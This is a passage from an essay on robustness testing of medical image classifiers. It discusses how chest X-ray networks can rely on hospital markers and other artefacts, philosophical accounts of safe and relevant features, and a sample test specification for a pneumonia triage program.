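Buckner also argues that whether something is an artefact depends on one's purpose. The director of a *Star Trek* film added lens flares deliberately, so in that film they are part of the picture. The reversed light and dark in Mount Sinai's X-rays is an artefact for someone diagnosing pneumonia, but the right feature for someone checking which scanner took each picture.

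He proposes, among other things, applying many different methods to the same data and trusting a pattern more if it keeps turning up. This would help with artefacts that one type of network produces, but not with the marker, which is in the pictures and which any good network could find. To deal with the marker, one has to vary the hospitals and scanners instead.

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) says that which similarities between people and machines matter depends on the purpose of the comparison, such as explaining human thought, deciding on a system's legal or ethical status, or replacing human labour. Someone who uses a network to study how radiologists see should want it to miss what they miss, but a hospital that wants to find more pneumonia has no reason to want this.

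He also warns against comparing machines with idealised people. People's explanations of their own decisions are often poor guides to what caused them, which is a problem for the demand that a program use only what a doctor would use. A radiologist may sincerely say that she looks only at the lungs and still be influenced by the sight of a hospital bed. To find out, one would have to test her as one tests the program, with and without the bed in the image.

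The invisible pattern may still be unsafe to use. Doctors' inability to see it is a reason to investigate where it comes from, but a weak reason to reject it once its source is known.

### Which errors must a program rule out?

Vandenburgh (2023) asks in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* when people should trust a program's answers, and he holds that a high rate of correct answers is not enough. His main example is a program that detects Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Its developers took the positive and negative X-rays from different collections, and the program relies partly on the amount of space above the patient's shoulders.

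He compares this with a stopped clock that shows 8:14. Someone who happens to look at it at 8:14 has a true belief and good evidence for it, but doesn't know the time, because the belief would have been the same a minute later. Many philosophers say that knowledge must be "safe", meaning that the belief could not easily have been wrong. For a program, this means:

an answer is safe if it is correct in every nearby situation in which the program gives the same answer.

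The reverse of an invariance test checks whether the program's answer is still correct when it stays the same after a change to the image. For example, in an X-ray with pneumonia that the program has flagged, one can replace the infected lungs with healthy ones and leave the marker and everything else in place. If the program still flags the image, its first answer was right but unsafe. DeGrave and colleagues, whose study Vandenburgh cites, made pictures of this kind for Covid-19, with healthy lungs and the background features of Covid patients, and the program did worse on them.

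A high rate of correct answers can mean little when few patients have the disease. In Indiana, 99.9% of the patients the jointly trained network cleared did not have pneumonia. But 99% of all patients there didn't have it, so a program that cleared everyone would have been right almost as often.

Vandenburgh requires a program to withstand only the changes one can expect where it is used. Suppose a program mistakes SARS, a related disease, for Covid-19. Where SARS is very rare, the program's Covid diagnoses can still be safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, all its Covid diagnoses are unsafe, even the correct ones, because each patient with Covid could easily have had SARS instead. This partly answers Bell and Wang's complaint, since the place of use determines the range of conditions to test.

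His account is also more permissive than the demand for relevance. He describes a toy program that has to report whether x is 0 or 1 and also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 too. It calculates

z = x + 0.3 × x × y

and answers "1" if z is above 0.5. If x is 0, z is 0. If x is 1, z is 1 or 1.3. The program uses y in its calculation, but y never affects the answer, so the answer is always correct and safe. An inspection of the program's workings would raise an alarm, while an invariance test would find a flip rate of zero. For most purposes the test is the better guide here.

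It is hard to decide which situations are nearby. Vandenburgh suggests that a situation might count if its probability is above some threshold, but someone has to choose the threshold, and it is hard to see how they could do so without considering how bad an error would be. Also, not every program has to provide knowledge. When the jointly trained network's threshold was set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, only 1.3% of the patients it flagged in Indiana had pneumonia. Such a flag doesn't justify believing that a patient has pneumonia, but it could still give a doctor a reason to look.

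### Can causes settle the matter?

One could object that causes, rather than purposes, determine whether the marker is relevant. Moving the marker doesn't change the patient's lungs, and the patient's recovery doesn't move the marker. These facts hold whatever a hospital wants from its software. On this view, causal structure limits which features interests can make relevant or irrelevant.

Buckner's 2020 paper offers some support for this. He suggests that scientists could use interventions to recognise artefacts, since they usually want to control things as well as predict them. In his example, taking medicine for his migraine would have removed the disturbance from his vision without changing anything in the forest. He adds that requiring this of every useful feature may be too strict, because some sciences manage with patterns that are merely stable across many situations.

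The reply is right that causes limit what anyone can reasonably demand of the program. If a change to the image removes every visible trace of the infection, the evidence is gone, even if a developer wants the program's answer to stay the same. Once someone has chosen a purpose for the program, whether relying on the marker serves that purpose is a matter of fact.

Causal relationships don't determine a program's purpose, and the features they identify as relevant aren't always the ones a doctor would choose. An X-ray does not cause pneumonia, so the features that count as causal must be effects of the disease, such as shadows on the lungs. A chest tube is also an effect of the disease it treats, because a doctor inserts it after noticing that a lung has collapsed. A rule that admits all effects of the disease would therefore admit the tube, which is useless for finding patients whom nobody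 has diagnosed yet. Excluding the tube requires specifying that the program's purpose is to find undiagnosed patients.

The rule can also exclude too much. Bell and Wang give the example of moonlight and tides, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Brighter nights don't cause larger tides, so a researcher who wants to explain the tides should reject moonlight as a cause. But a fisherman without a tide table can still use moonlight to predict the tides fairly well.

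Causal structure therefore works best as a check on a purpose that someone has already stated. Using it also requires knowledge that is often missing. Zech and colleagues could not fully determine which differences between the hospitals caused their results, even with more than 150,000 X-rays.

### A written specification

A developer must make these decisions, but can write them down before testing. The specification below, for an invented pneumonia program, fills in the four parts that Freiesleben and Grote require of a robustness claim, using "range" for what they call the domain. It also adds what the X-ray case shows to be missing.

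| | |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To choose which chest X-rays from the emergency departments of five named hospitals a radiologist reads first. A radiologist reads all of them the same day. |
| Correct answer | "Urgent" if at least two of three radiologists, who see the X-ray and the patient's records but not the program's answer, diagnose pneumonia. Otherwise "routine". |
| Target | The program's answer for each X-ray, and the share of pneumonia cases it marks "urgent". |
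| Modifier | The marker (erased, moved, or replaced with another hospital's), the scanner, the way the archive stores the picture, the hospital and the date. |
| Range | Adults, front views, and every fixed or portable scanner in the five departments, with X-rays from the last 12 months. Children and other hospitals are outside the range. |
| Tolerance | Edits to the marker may change at most 1% of answers. The program must mark at least 90% of pneumonia cases "urgent" at each hospital and with each type of scanner, not just on average. |
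| Changes that must alter the answer | The same patient, scanner and type of marker, once with pneumonia and once after the lungs have cleared. |
| People consulted | Radiologists, emergency doctors, X-ray technicians, patients' representatives and the developer. |

Several of the other entries depend on the purpose. The program is for new arrivals, so the test must include patients who have had no treatment. A radiologist reads every X-ray, so a missed case means a delay of some hours, and 90% may be acceptable. It would not be acceptable if nobody read the routine X-rays.

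The tolerances also determine how many X-rays the test needs. If the true flip rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no flips in 300 X-rays would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So even if no answer changes, the tester needs about 300 X-rays to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. The jointly trained network caught 38 of the 39 Indiana cases, or 97%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 86.5% to 99.9%. That result would not be enough to show that the program finds 90% of cases.

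The date is in the specification because performance can change within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* that a network for detecting Covid-19 had an AUC of 0.76 on its original collection and 0.67 on another collection from the same institution that ended almost a year later. The two collections overlap in time and may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that time was the cause, but it is a good reason to repeat the test with new X-rays.

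The pairs in the row for changes that must alter the answer are meant to catch a program that ignores the lungs, such as one that has learned "this marker means pneumonia". As with the cows and camels, the program passes a pair only if it gets both answers right. Lungs can look cloudy for weeks after a patient feels better, so radiologists have to confirm that the second X-ray is clear.

The last row follows a 2022 proposal by Lopez-Paz and colleagues. As Bell and Wang report it, parties with differing interests, including developers and intended users, should define the tests. This helps in practice because these people know different things. A technician could have told Zech and colleagues about the reversed pictures before they trained anything. Emergency doctors would think of the patient without a chest tube, and patients' representatives might ask for separate results for heavier patients,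 which the specification above doesn't yet require.

The proposal includes no procedure for settling disagreements between the parties. Emergency doctors may want the program to catch 95% of cases, while radiologists may object that at this level the jointly trained network flagged 77% of the Indiana patients who didn't have pneumonia. More testing can make both figures more precise, but someone still has to choose between catching more cases and raising fewer false alarms. The specification should record who made the choice and which objections they overruled.
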